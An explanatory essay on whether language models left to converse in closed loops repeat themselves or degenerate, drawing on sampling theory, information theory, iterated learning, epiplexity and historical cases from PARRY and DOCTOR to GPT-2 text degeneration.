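# Do language models repeat themselves or degenerate when left to interact?

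## The argument, and what would make it true

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large collection of human writing, adjusting its numerical weights until it predicts well how a passage continues. The result is a base model, which only predicts. To make chatbots such as ChatGPT, developers tune base models further, using examples and rewards, to answer questions and carry out tasks. This is called post-training. Usually a person types something and the model answers, but developers also connect models so that one model's output becomes another's input. They use such groups for work in science, engineering and creative writing. If the models receive only their own or each other's output after the opening text, or seed, the arrangement is called a closed loop.

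Can a closed loop go on producing anything new? People asked a version of this long before there were language models: Ada Lovelace denied in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could originate anything, and Alan Turing asked a century later whether a machine might turn one injected idea into many. The present-day argument for a negative answer runs like this:

1. The text on which developers train a model is finite.
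2. The model learns the distribution of that text: which words follow which, and how often.
3. The model can generate only from what it learned.
4. When models exchange messages, no information enters from outside.
5. So models that talk only to each other stay inside a bounded space of things they can say, and in time they drift into a small and repetitive part of it.

The text is finite, and that is not in dispute. The other premises are true on one reading and false on another, depending on how a model picks its words.

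### How a model generates text

Given some text, a model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary. (The entries are tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "word" will do here.) A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If word *i* has the score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. The program then draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes a fresh set of scores for the next word. The weights stay fixed throughout. What changes is the context, the text so far, and every word already drawn affects the words still to come. In a conversation between two models, each message joins the context from which the other model computes its reply.

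Suppose only four words could follow "The ship sailed into the". The table shows invented probabilities for these words at temperature 1 and how several common settings change those probabilities.

| Next word | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| storm | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| fog | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.11 |
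| library | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

A low temperature favours the likely words and a high one flattens the differences, but neither removes any words. The settings in the two columns on the right do remove words. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable words, and top-p sampling keeps only the smallest group of top words whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. At temperature 0 the program always takes the highest-scoring word, so one seed yields one continuation, barring technical noise.

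### Possible and probable

The premise that a model can generate only from what it learned is false if it is about the model's support, meaning the set of outputs to which the model gives a probability above zero. The exponential function is positive for every finite score, so under plain sampling every word has a probability above zero at every step. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, so it is also above zero. The support therefore contains every sequence of words up to the maximum length, including sentences unlike anything in the training text. Computers round extremely small numbers down to zero, and operators sometimes block particular words, but these exceptions do not have much to do with the training text being finite.

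This establishes little, though, because a program that draws words from a dictionary at random can produce the same outputs, and nobody would call it inventive. The probability of one exact passage also tells us little, since a hundred words drawn at a probability of one half each have a joint probability of about 8 in 10³¹, and the passage may still be dull. The total probability of a *kind* of output is what matters. If outputs of some kind turn up once in a trillion attempts, a loop that runs for a thousand rounds will almost certainly never contain one. Training data can make an output so rare that it doesn't matter in practice that the model could produce it.

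A cut-off rule can make nearly every hundred-word human passage impossible for a model to reproduce. Suppose the model's probabilities match human writing exactly, and a top-p rule keeps words covering nine-tenths of the probability at each step. A human writer's next word then falls outside the kept group one time in ten, so the chance that a hundred-word human passage stays inside throughout is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The model can still produce an enormous number of other passages. Unlimited training data would not remove this restriction, because it comes from the operator's setting.

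### Three claims in one argument

The argument runs together three claims that call for different evidence.

The possibility claim is that training data limit what a model *can* produce. A result that nobody had found before would refute it, because the training text could not have contained that result. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge lists several candidates from the summer of 2026, including announced refutations of the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, which is about 30 years old, and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture. In January of that year, Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, had said that models were not ready for novel discoveries, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries*. A defender of the claim can reply that the refutations were implicit in mathematics the models had already learned, but this expands "what it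 learned" to include everything that follows from what it learned, so the limit no longer excludes much that anyone would want a model to produce.

The tendency claim is that training data limit what a model *usually* produces, so a single brilliant output does not refute it. One can test the claim by giving a model the same open-ended request many times and comparing its answers with an equal number of human answers. If the model's answers varied as much in meaning as the human ones, that would count against the claim. Less variation would support it but would not show that the training data are the cause, because post-training also changes the model's output probabilities and could be what narrows its answers.

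The interaction claim is that exchanging messages narrows the output further. Testing it requires a comparison with the same model working without the exchange, either answering afresh each time or reading only its own earlier output. If the late rounds of a closed loop are as varied as the early ones, and as varied as the output in that comparison, then interaction has not narrowed the output, even if the conversation is dull.

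This claim does not follow from the other two. A bounded space can be very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of a hundred words, so no loop will run out of them. Even in a small space, a process need not settle in one part. A king moved at random on a chessboard never leaves the 64 squares, but it keeps visiting all of them. The conclusion follows only if closed loops have an attractor, a region of behaviour that they enter from many starting points and then stay in. Whether they have one has to be tested by experiment.

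The premise that no information enters is weaker than it looks, too. Random sampling puts something new into the text at every step, although it is information about the draw and not about the world. Computation can also make explicit what was only implicit. Misra (2026), in *Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows Where It Stops*, uses the number pi to separate two measures of complexity, and his example does some work here as well: a program of a few lines generates digits that go on for ever without repeating. A closed system with a very short description can therefore avoid repetition indefinitely. (Whether its output is worth reading is another matter.)

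### What "degenerate" covers

Writers use "degenerate" for at least three different failures, and a measure that detects one can miss another. A model may repeat a sentence verbatim until someone stops it. It may stay on one theme while varying the wording, as when two chatbots keep thanking each other in new phrases. Or it may produce strings of words or characters with no recoverable meaning.

The main distinction is between lexical diversity, the variety of words and phrases, and semantic diversity, the variety of meaning. Verbatim looping lowers both. A fixed theme in varied words lowers only the semantic kind. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, built their study of three-model groups around this difference. Their lexical measure is the number of distinct words a run has used so far. For meaning they use embeddings, lists of numbers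 that represent texts so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. They cut each run into blocks of ten rounds, compute an embedding $e_t$ for block *t*, and take

$$1 - \cos(e_t, e_1)$$

as the distance the conversation has moved from its opening block. A value near zero means that the text is still about much the same thing. A second measure compares separate runs at the same point in time, to see whether they end up in the same place. What Kong and colleagues call semantic collapse is a narrowing of meaning while the weights stay fixed, which separates it from model collapse, the loss of variety when developers train successive models on earlier models' output.

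A running count of distinct words can never fall, so only its rate of growth can be evidence of invention. Nonsense also distorts both this count and the embedding distances. When Kong and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 2 for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, the vocabulary grew about 36-fold, while the distance from the opening block fell from 0.15 to 0.02 and the distance between runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. A likely reason is that a run garbled from its first round stays close to its own garbled opening, and that different garbled texts get similar embeddings. In a different trial, they trained models by reinforcement learning (tuning by reward) to give more diverse output, and the distance between runs rose because each run had degenerated into different repetitive gibberish. A high diversity score can therefore come from a broken model, so somebody has to read the transcripts.

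### Who makes the argument today

Hardly anyone with a technical reputation defends all five steps as they stand above. The prominent statements each take up a part.

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, comes closest to the possibility claim. He writes that training gives high probability to sequences that appear in the data and low probability to sequences that do not. That low probability is still not zero. His deeper complaint is that a model learns the statistics of its training text without the mechanism that produced it: "Deep learning learns the outputs. It does not learn the program." His example is the 1887 experiment in which Michelson and Morley failed to detect the aether, the medium through which physicists then believed light travelled. Lorentz and FitzGerald saved the old theory with a correction, while Einstein replaced it. The a16z Show quotes a test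 Misra has proposed, which is to train a model only on physics from before 1916 or 1911 and see whether it arrives at relativity. The phrase most often attached to his name is that models are "confined to the statistical manifold of their training data", where a manifold is roughly a thin surface inside a much larger space. It comes from gentic.news' *Columbia CS Professor Argues LLMs Are Fundamentally Limited for Scientific Discovery*, which was paraphrasing him at second hand.

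Misra's bound applies to new conceptual frameworks, so models can still do a good deal within existing ones. One of his February 2026 essays, listed on Columbia's *Talks & Media* page, is titled "AI Can Prove Theorems. It Can't Pick Which Ones Matter." Zahavy (2026) argues similarly in *LLMs can't jump* that models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but lack a mechanism for coming up with new explanatory hypotheses. The summer's mathematical results do little to weaken either view, since refuting a conjecture answers a question that somebody else had already posed.

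Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the tendency claim in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He said that samples from a model are "silently collapsed", meaning that each looks fine by itself but together they cover a tiny part of the space of possible thoughts. ChatGPT, he said, "only has like three jokes", and a model asked ten times for its reflections on a book chapter gives the same answer each time. A model that keeps training on its own reflections therefore gets worse, he argued. He first said that there might be no fundamental solution. When Patel pressed him, he said that he did not know whether the problem was fundamental, and that one could probably train a model to give more varied answers, at the risk of its drifting into a private language. He suspected that developers had neglected variety because most paid tasks do not need it. In his view, people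 collapse too and end up revisiting the same thoughts. He rejected the possibility claim for models trained by reinforcement learning, which he said can find solutions "that a human might never come up with".

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that agents need contact with the world. They think imitating people will probably never yield superhuman ability in many important fields, because new theorems and technologies lie outside existing human text. In their example, an agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have reasoned about a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have reasoned as Newton did. Moving from the earlier way of thinking to the later one took experiments. Without such grounding,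 an agent, however sophisticated, would become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

That is this section's argument, except that the loop is open to outside feedback, which they consider decisive. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. In a later talk, reported in The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton argued that discovery needs variation, evaluation and selective retention. He said models supply the variation, but without evaluation a good new idea "flickers away and is lost". This seems a better account than the premise that models generate only from what they learned, because it allows that they can produce new ideas and explains why a closed loop might never build on them.

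Popular versions of the argument are less careful. The Blaze reported on a study in which many models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, and concluded that models "trained on finite datasets could not originate anything of their own". The study measured what models tend to say, and no amount of similarity in a sample of answers would show that they can't say anything original.

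The Princeton computer scientist Sanjeev Arora argues the opposite. According to Princeton's (2025) summary of his May 2025 talk, models do more than memorise: they learn to combine abstract skills in new ways, and human data need not be the gold standard for training. The number of possible combinations supports his argument. Suppose a model learns a thousand separate skills from its training text, such as using a metaphor, arguing by contradiction or writing as a lawyer would. There are more than eight trillion ways to choose five of them, and human writing can contain examples of only a small fraction. A model that can carry out most of those combinations on request goes far beyond its training text, even though it learned every skill there. So if "what it learned" means passages, the third premise fails for a much more interesting reason than the softmax. But in a closed loop nobody makes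 requests after the seed, and being able to combine any five skills when asked doesn't determine which combinations two models will reach when they have only each other's messages to go on.

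## Can a closed system produce anything new? Theory since 1843

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer, but never built it. Luigi Menabrea published a description of it in French in 1842, and Ada Lovelace translated it into English and added her own notes. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), she warned readers against exaggerated hopes for the machine, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything".

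People usually stop quoting there. In the longer passage, which Libarynth's *the analytical engine* reproduces, she adds that the engine can follow analysis but cannot anticipate any new truths, and that it is meant to make available what people already know. She also expected it to influence science indirectly, because putting formulae into a form that a machine could combine would lead people to see whole subjects differently. She did not think the engine's output had to be monotonous, either. The article *Note G* quotes another of her notes, in which she supposed that the engine might compose music "of any degree of complexity or extent" if somebody first expressed the relations between pitched sounds in symbols.

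In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace in several ways. The mildest was that she had judged by the evidence available to her. He also argued that the Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If any such machine can originate things, the Engine could have done so too. He then considered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new, and asked who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by a teacher. Machines often surprised him, usually because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect. He thought people who denied that machines can surprise us were wrongly assuming that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once, a mistake he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians. People who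 assume this will see no virtue in "the mere working out of consequences from data and general principles".

That is a good reply to the claim that a loop with no new input can yield nothing new, but it does not show that a loop will keep going. Turing raised that question separately later in the paper. A machine given an idea might respond and then fall quiet, he wrote, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared the machine to an atomic pile. The disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away in a pile below critical size but grows in a large enough one. He suggested that most human minds are "subcritical" and produce on average less than one idea in reply to each idea they receive. A few are supercritical, and one idea may lead them to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical but offered no proof either way, and he described these paragraphs as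 "recitations tending to produce belief".

If each idea leads on average to 0.8 further ideas, one injected idea produces 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 ideas in all, including itself. If each leads to 1.2, the expected total has no limit. Any neutron can help keep a nuclear reaction going, but a repeated idea adds nothing to a conversation, so anyone applying the test to a conversation has to count *new* ideas rather than words, which a language model can produce indefinitely. Kong and colleagues revived Turing's question in 2026 with their groups of three models.

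### What processing cannot add

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, supplies the most respectable argument against closed loops. It measures uncertainty by entropy,

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)},$$

so that a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certainty has an entropy of 0. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the amount by which learning *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. Now suppose that *X* leads to *Y* and *Y* leads to *Z*, with *Z* depending on *X* only through *Y*. The data processing inequality is then

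$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

This means an observer can learn no more about *X* from *Z* than from *Y*. A photocopy of a photocopy cannot be a better guide to the original than the first copy. The result holds whether the processing is deterministic or random.

To apply this to a closed loop, let *X* be some fact about the world, *Y* the models' training text, and *Z* everything the models write to each other. The argument against closed loops is right that, however long the models talk, their conversation cannot be a better guide to *X* than the training text was. Two models whose training text ends in June cannot work out by discussion which horse won a race in July. They can at most estimate each horse's chances from what the text contains.

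The inequality limits only how much information *Z* can contain about *X*. *Z* can still have far more entropy than *X* if the processing adds random choices. Processing doesn't have to lose information either, since a perfect copy satisfies the inequality with the two sides equal. The inequality also doesn't measure the value of working things out. The axioms of arithmetic determine every theorem that follows from them, so a proof adds zero bits of information in Shannon's sense, even when it teaches us something.

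The inequality also requires *Z* to depend on *X* only through *Y*. If *X* is the seed and *Y* and *Z* are later messages, this condition fails whenever the model writing *Z* can still read the seed in its context. Kong and colleagues use this inequality and related results only as motivating analogies, because the results need stronger assumptions than their systems satisfy.

### Losing the start without losing variety

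Even where the inequality does apply, it is easy to read too much into it. Take an invented conversation that at each turn is either on ordinary topics or on consciousness. From ordinary topics it moves to consciousness with probability 0.10 a turn, and from consciousness it moves back with probability 0.02. If it opens on ordinary topics, the probability that it is on consciousness at turn *t* is

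$$p_t = \frac{0.10}{0.10+0.02}\left(1-0.88^{\,t}\right).$$

The fraction in front is 0.83, the long-run share of turns spent on consciousness. A random process's stationary distribution is the share of time it spends in each state in the long run, once its starting point no longer matters. The table shows how quickly the conversation approaches this distribution. The last column shows how much one could learn from the current topic about the opening topic, if a coin toss had decided whether to open on ordinary topics or on consciousness.

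| Turn | Chance of being on consciousness | Entropy of the topic (bits) | Information about the opening (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 49% | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 82% | 0.69 | 0.0006 |
| Long run | 83% | 0.65 | 0 |

By turn 30 the topic carries almost no information about the opening, as expected from the inequality. But the topic's entropy rises from 0 to a peak near turn 7, when the two topics are about equally likely, and then falls to about 0.65 bits in the long run. Someone who started measuring at turn 7 would therefore report narrowing, even though the entropy ends higher than it was at turn 0.

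If the chance of moving back is 0.10 instead of 0.02, the conversation ends up evenly divided between the two topics, with an entropy of 1 bit. If it is zero, every run ends on consciousness and stays there, with an entropy of 0. The opening becomes irrelevant in all three cases, so its irrelevance is not evidence of collapse. Collapse depends on how readily the conversation leaves a topic, which is an empirical question and hard to answer from short transcripts. With a 0.02 chance of leaving, two-thirds of the conversations that reach consciousness at turn 10 will still be there at turn 30 without having left, and a reader could easily conclude that they would never leave.

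A pack of cards is a starker example of the same point. A new pack has a known order, so its entropy is zero. After thorough shuffling, nobody can tell from the order how the pack began, and the entropy is about 226 bits, the highest possible. The randomness of the shuffling was the only thing that came from outside.

Two copies of a language model in conversation form a much larger version of the same process if their weights are fixed and they can read only a limited stretch of recent text. The state is whatever text is currently in view. Plain sampling gives every word some chance of being chosen, so any stretch of text can eventually follow any other. A standard theorem then guarantees that the loop approaches the same stationary distribution from any opening text. The theorem does not determine how long this takes or whether the distribution is broad or narrow. It also does not apply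 to many real set-ups. If the software keeps the opening instruction in view throughout, the long-run behaviour can depend on that instruction, and a cut-off rule such as top-p can make some texts unreachable from others.

At temperature 0 there is a stronger guarantee. The loop has no randomness and only finitely many possible states, so it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle forever. But the number of possible states is so large that the first repetition could take many billions of years. When an actual loop starts repeating after twenty turns, the explanation has to come from the model's probabilities.

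### Iterated learning

Cognitive scientists who study how languages change have a theory of what the stationary distribution should look like. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, modelled a line of learners in which each learns a language from what the previous one said, and then speaks to the next. The learners are Bayesian. Each begins with a prior, a probability $P(h)$ for every possible language *h* before hearing anything, and after hearing data *d* works out the posterior,

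$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

If each learner draws a language at random from its posterior, the distribution of languages along the line settles into the prior, whatever language the first speaker used. The languages therefore come to reflect the learners' prior biases. This happens because, when a speaker's language is distributed according to the prior, averaging the next learner's posterior over everything the speaker might say gives the prior again.

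A small example shows how much depends on whether learners pick a language at random. There are two languages, A with a prior of 0.7 and B with a prior of 0.3, and each generation passes a single word to the next. Speakers of A usually say "a" and speakers of B usually say "b", but each says the other word with a probability called the noise. Learners called samplers draw a language at random from their posterior, while maximisers always choose the language with the higher posterior probability.

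| Noise | Long-run share of A among samplers | Long-run share of A among maximisers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Noise affects only how fast the line reaches 0.7 for samplers, but for maximisers it changes where the line ends up. When the noise is 0.4, a maximiser who hears "b" compares 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for A with 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for B and chooses A anyway, so nobody ever chooses B again. When the noise is 0.1, the values are 0.07 for A and 0.27 for B, so learners follow the word they hear. The language then flips in one generation out of ten in either direction, and the prior has no effect.

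Even a much weaker preference can take over completely, since maximisers still end at 1.0 with a prior of only 0.55 for A and noise of 0.46. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) concluded more generally, in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* describes a dispute among linguists in which sceptics hold that passing a language on merely reveals biases already built into the learners. In the example above, this holds for samplers but not for maximisers, for whom the result also depends on how much reliable evidence each generation receives.

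The theory fits some model loops fairly well. Suppose a model rewrites a text, a fresh copy rewrites the result, and so on, with each copy receiving only the previous copy's output. No copy updates its weights, so the "learning" is only the effect of reading the text, and the tendencies left by training act as the prior. The original text should then matter less and less, and the model's own tendencies more. The way of choosing words should also matter, since running a model at temperature 0 resembles maximising. Converging to a prior doesn't necessarily narrow the output, though, because a model with broad tendencies could turn a narrow seed into a varied series of texts.

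Conversation fits less well, because each speaker can usually read the whole transcript. Suppose that Bayesian samplers with the same prior take turns, each reading everything said so far, drawing a language from the posterior and adding one word from it. Any given transcript is then exactly as likely as if one speaker had drawn a language from the prior at the start and used it throughout. About 70% of conversations therefore settle on A and 30% on B, and the speakers stop switching as evidence accumulates. A line of learners who each hear only one word never settles on one language. The set of conversations stays as varied as the prior even though each one narrows, so an experimenter may see collapse in a single long conversation but variety across many.

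Even the full-transcript version is an idealisation. A real model's probabilities for its next message may not fit together as a Bayesian's would, and two different models may have different priors. The result also assumes that no outside data enters the line. If half of the words in the example came from an outside source that always produced "b", samplers with noise of 0.1 would settle at about 0.35 for A instead of 0.7, which reverses their preference.

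### Computation and the limited observer

None of this answers Turing's complaint that working out consequences counts for nothing in such accounts. Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who really would see all the consequences of a fact at once. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, built a measure for observers who do not have unlimited time. Consider all the programs that can assign probabilities to some data *X* within a time limit *T*, and choose the one that minimises

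$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that this observer can extract. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. An endlessly repeated pattern scores low on both. A string of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity.

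By this accounting, computation can create information. Turing gave an informal example in 1950, a program he had written for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and replied to one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. Finzi and colleagues proved a modern counterpart for cryptographic random-number generators, short programs that stretch a small random key into a long string. The string has no more Shannon entropy than the key, but for an observer with a realistic time limit, its entropy is nearly its full length.

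That randomness is new, but it isn't what people want from a conversation, and the string's epiplexity is close to zero. They also tested cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They started with random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly, and there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because the output was unpredictable to them. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly as they received more computation, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run.

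A closed, simple system can therefore produce output that is dull, random or worth studying. A defender of Lovelace can answer, with some justification, that the structure was in the rule all along. When Finzi and colleagues let a model work through the intermediate rows of rule 54 one at a time, its measured epiplexity dropped abruptly once it had enough computation, probably because it had found the short rule and needed nothing else. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) similarly points out that the epiplexity of a market simulator's prices can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. But theorems are "in" the axioms in the same sense, and people still have to find them, so a system without outside input can still yield something new to someone. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes another measure, predictive V-information, under which computation can also create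 usable information, contrary to the classical inequality.

Epiplexity measures the amount of structure, and Finzi and colleagues stress that this structure is not guaranteed to help with any particular task. They trained models on chess games written either as moves followed by the final board or as the board followed by the moves. The board-first version had higher epiplexity, and models trained on it were better at judging which side was likely to win, but no better at chess puzzles. The researchers' quicker way of estimating epiplexity, from how a model's prediction error falls during training, is a heuristic. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) adds that epiplexity measures how much structure is available in principle, not how a learner extracts it. This difference matters when two fixed models converse, because they can use what they work out only while it remains in their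 context.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, applied the measure to self-play, in which a system interacts with copies of itself. A language model invented programming problems, solved them and trained on the results. If computation steadily created learnable structure, the epiplexity of the problems should have risen each round, but it rose and fell. Meanwhile, the model got worse at solving problems, and the ones it invented fell into a few patterns. The experiments were small, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that few people have yet validated the measure. They argue that such a loop needs a model whose capacity grows and a supply of outside material, but their experiments show only that a loop without them faltered.

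## Early chatbots and text generators that repeated themselves, 1972–2022

The earliest well-known conversation between two programs took place on 18 September 1972. PARRY, running at Stanford, imitated a man with paranoia, and DOCTOR, running at the company BBN, imitated a psychotherapist. Cerf (1973), in *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR*, printed the whole session for his colleagues' entertainment. Both programs repeat themselves. PARRY says six times that it went to the races. DOCTOR cycles through five stock replies, such as "Please go on" and "What does that suggest to you?", in the same order throughout, skipping one of them once.

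DOCTOR's rules explain most of this. If a sentence contained a word on its list, DOCTOR built a reply around that word, often by turning the sentence back on the speaker. Otherwise it gave the next stock reply. PARRY's script included protests such as "You keep asking me the same things, why not change the topic?" But "same" was evidently one of DOCTOR's listed words, so it replied "In what way?", and it answered two later complaints containing the word with questions about resemblance and similarity. The conversation ended after PARRY said goodbye.

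The premise that a machine generates only from what somebody put into it is nearly true of a program like DOCTOR. Every reply was either a sentence its programmer had written or a rearrangement of PARRY's words, and a program that steps through a list of five has to come back to the start. A neural network has no such list, so there must be another explanation when two networks repeat themselves.

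### Two neural networks in conversation

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) had two copies of a network talk to each other. The network had been trained to reply using about 80 million pairs of subtitle lines. In one conversation, an agent said it was going to the restroom, the other replied "See you later", and from then on both said only "See you later". In another, one agent soon said it didn't understand what the other meant, the other answered "You don't know what you are saying", and they kept repeating these two lines in turn.

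Dull replies are common in the training text and fit almost any remark, so the network gave them high probability. The agents could not stop repeating themselves because each one read at most the previous two turns and searched for the best-scoring reply instead of drawing one at random. The same two turns therefore always led to the same reply. Once two turns of "See you later" had produced a third, every later reply was also "See you later".

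Li and colleagues then tuned the network by reinforcement learning while it talked to a copy of itself. The reward for each turn was

$$r = 0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3.$$

The term $r_1$ is higher when the turn is less likely to draw one of eight dull replies the researchers had listed. The term $r_2$ is $-\log\cos(h_i, h_{i+1})$, where the two *h*'s are the network's numerical representations of successive turns by the same agent. An agent that says the same thing twice scores zero on it. The last term, $r_3$, measures coherence by how probable the reply is given the conversation so far and how well one could guess the previous turn from the reply. "I don't know" scores low on the second measure because it could follow almost anything.

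| System | Average turns before a dull or repeated reply | Distinct words per word generated | Distinct word pairs per word generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 2.68 | 0.0062 | 0.015 |
| Coherence score only | 3.40 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| Full reward | 4.48 | 0.017 | 0.041 |

The conversation lengths somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because a conversation counted as over when an agent used a listed dull phrase, and the reward had trained the agents not to provoke such phrases. The human judgements are better evidence, and they suggest that the tuning improved how conversations developed much more than it improved individual replies. Judges preferred the full-reward system's five-turn conversations to those of the coherence-only system in 72% of cases and the reverse in 12%. For single replies, the figures were 40% and 36%.

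The reward did not get rid of the loops, because it compared each turn only with the same agent's previous turn, and the agents could avoid the penalty by alternating between lines. In one run they kept asking each other's name and age, always answering "Daniel" and "Twelve". Even in the sample conversation that Li and colleagues chose to show the improvement, the tuned agents reached the two lines about not knowing what the other was talking about, one turn later than the untuned agents.

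### Facebook's negotiating agents

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents at Facebook on 5,808 human negotiations over books, hats and balls, then let them practise against each other for points. Some of the agents produced lines like "balls have zero to me to me to me". Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me to* quotes this output at greater length. Much of the press reported that Facebook had shut down an experiment because its AI had invented a language.

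Netimperative calls the reports of a shutdown false. The strange phrases arose because the agents' points depended on the deal. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said that "there was no reward to sticking to English language", according to The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*. Lewis and colleagues found that the agents drifted away from human language when both were learning at once, so they kept one agent's weights fixed and updated the other on human dialogues once after every four reward-based updates. The strange phrases are poor evidence about closed loops of fixed models, because these agents' weights were changing under a reward that had nothing to do with English.

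### Why the likeliest text repeats itself

A single model can also repeat itself without a partner. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model, the openings of web documents and had it continue them for up to 200 tokens. They generated 5,000 passages and compared several rules for choosing words. Greedy decoding takes the most likely word at every step, as at temperature 0. Beam search tracks several promising continuations at once to look for the most probable overall passage. Given an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search produced text that repeated the name "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México" over and over.

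| Rule | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 continuations | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40, at temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

A passage counted as a loop if it ended with the same phrase repeated at least three times. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A value of 12 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely words. Human text has far higher perplexity than text produced by greedy decoding or beam search. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious.

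The most probable text can be monotonous even when the model is perfect. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times more likely than any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Nobody would expect to see 100 heads, because there are so many mixed sequences. But a program that had the coin's exact probabilities and always chose the more likely side would produce heads forever. So a loop at temperature 0 does not show that the model learned too little or that its training text was too small.

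Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of another repetition, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by repeating sentences up to 100 times in the context of a model trained on Wikipedia text. After "I love oranges. I love", for instance, the model gives "oranges" a higher probability than after "I love" alone. A single earlier occurrence of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its words. With further repetitions, the probability rose almost without interruption and then levelled off.

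Sentences with a higher initial probability became more probable faster as they were repeated, and soon reached high levels. Greedy decoding tends to produce these sentences, which are the most likely to start a loop. Consecutive repeated sentences make up only about 0.02% of the training text, so the model did not simply learn this behavior by imitation. Xu and colleagues suspect that it learned copying as a shortcut, because names and set phrases recur in long documents.

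Random sampling helps a model stop repeating itself, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that repetition has raised the probability of each word in a ten-word sentence to 0.9. Greedy decoding will repeat the sentence forever. Plain sampling repeats it in full with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and usually breaks the loop within one or two repetitions. If the probability per word is 0.99, the sentence repeats about nine more times on average. Lowering the temperature also makes repetition more likely. If one other word holds the remaining 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 raises 0.9 to 0.988, close to the 0.99 case.

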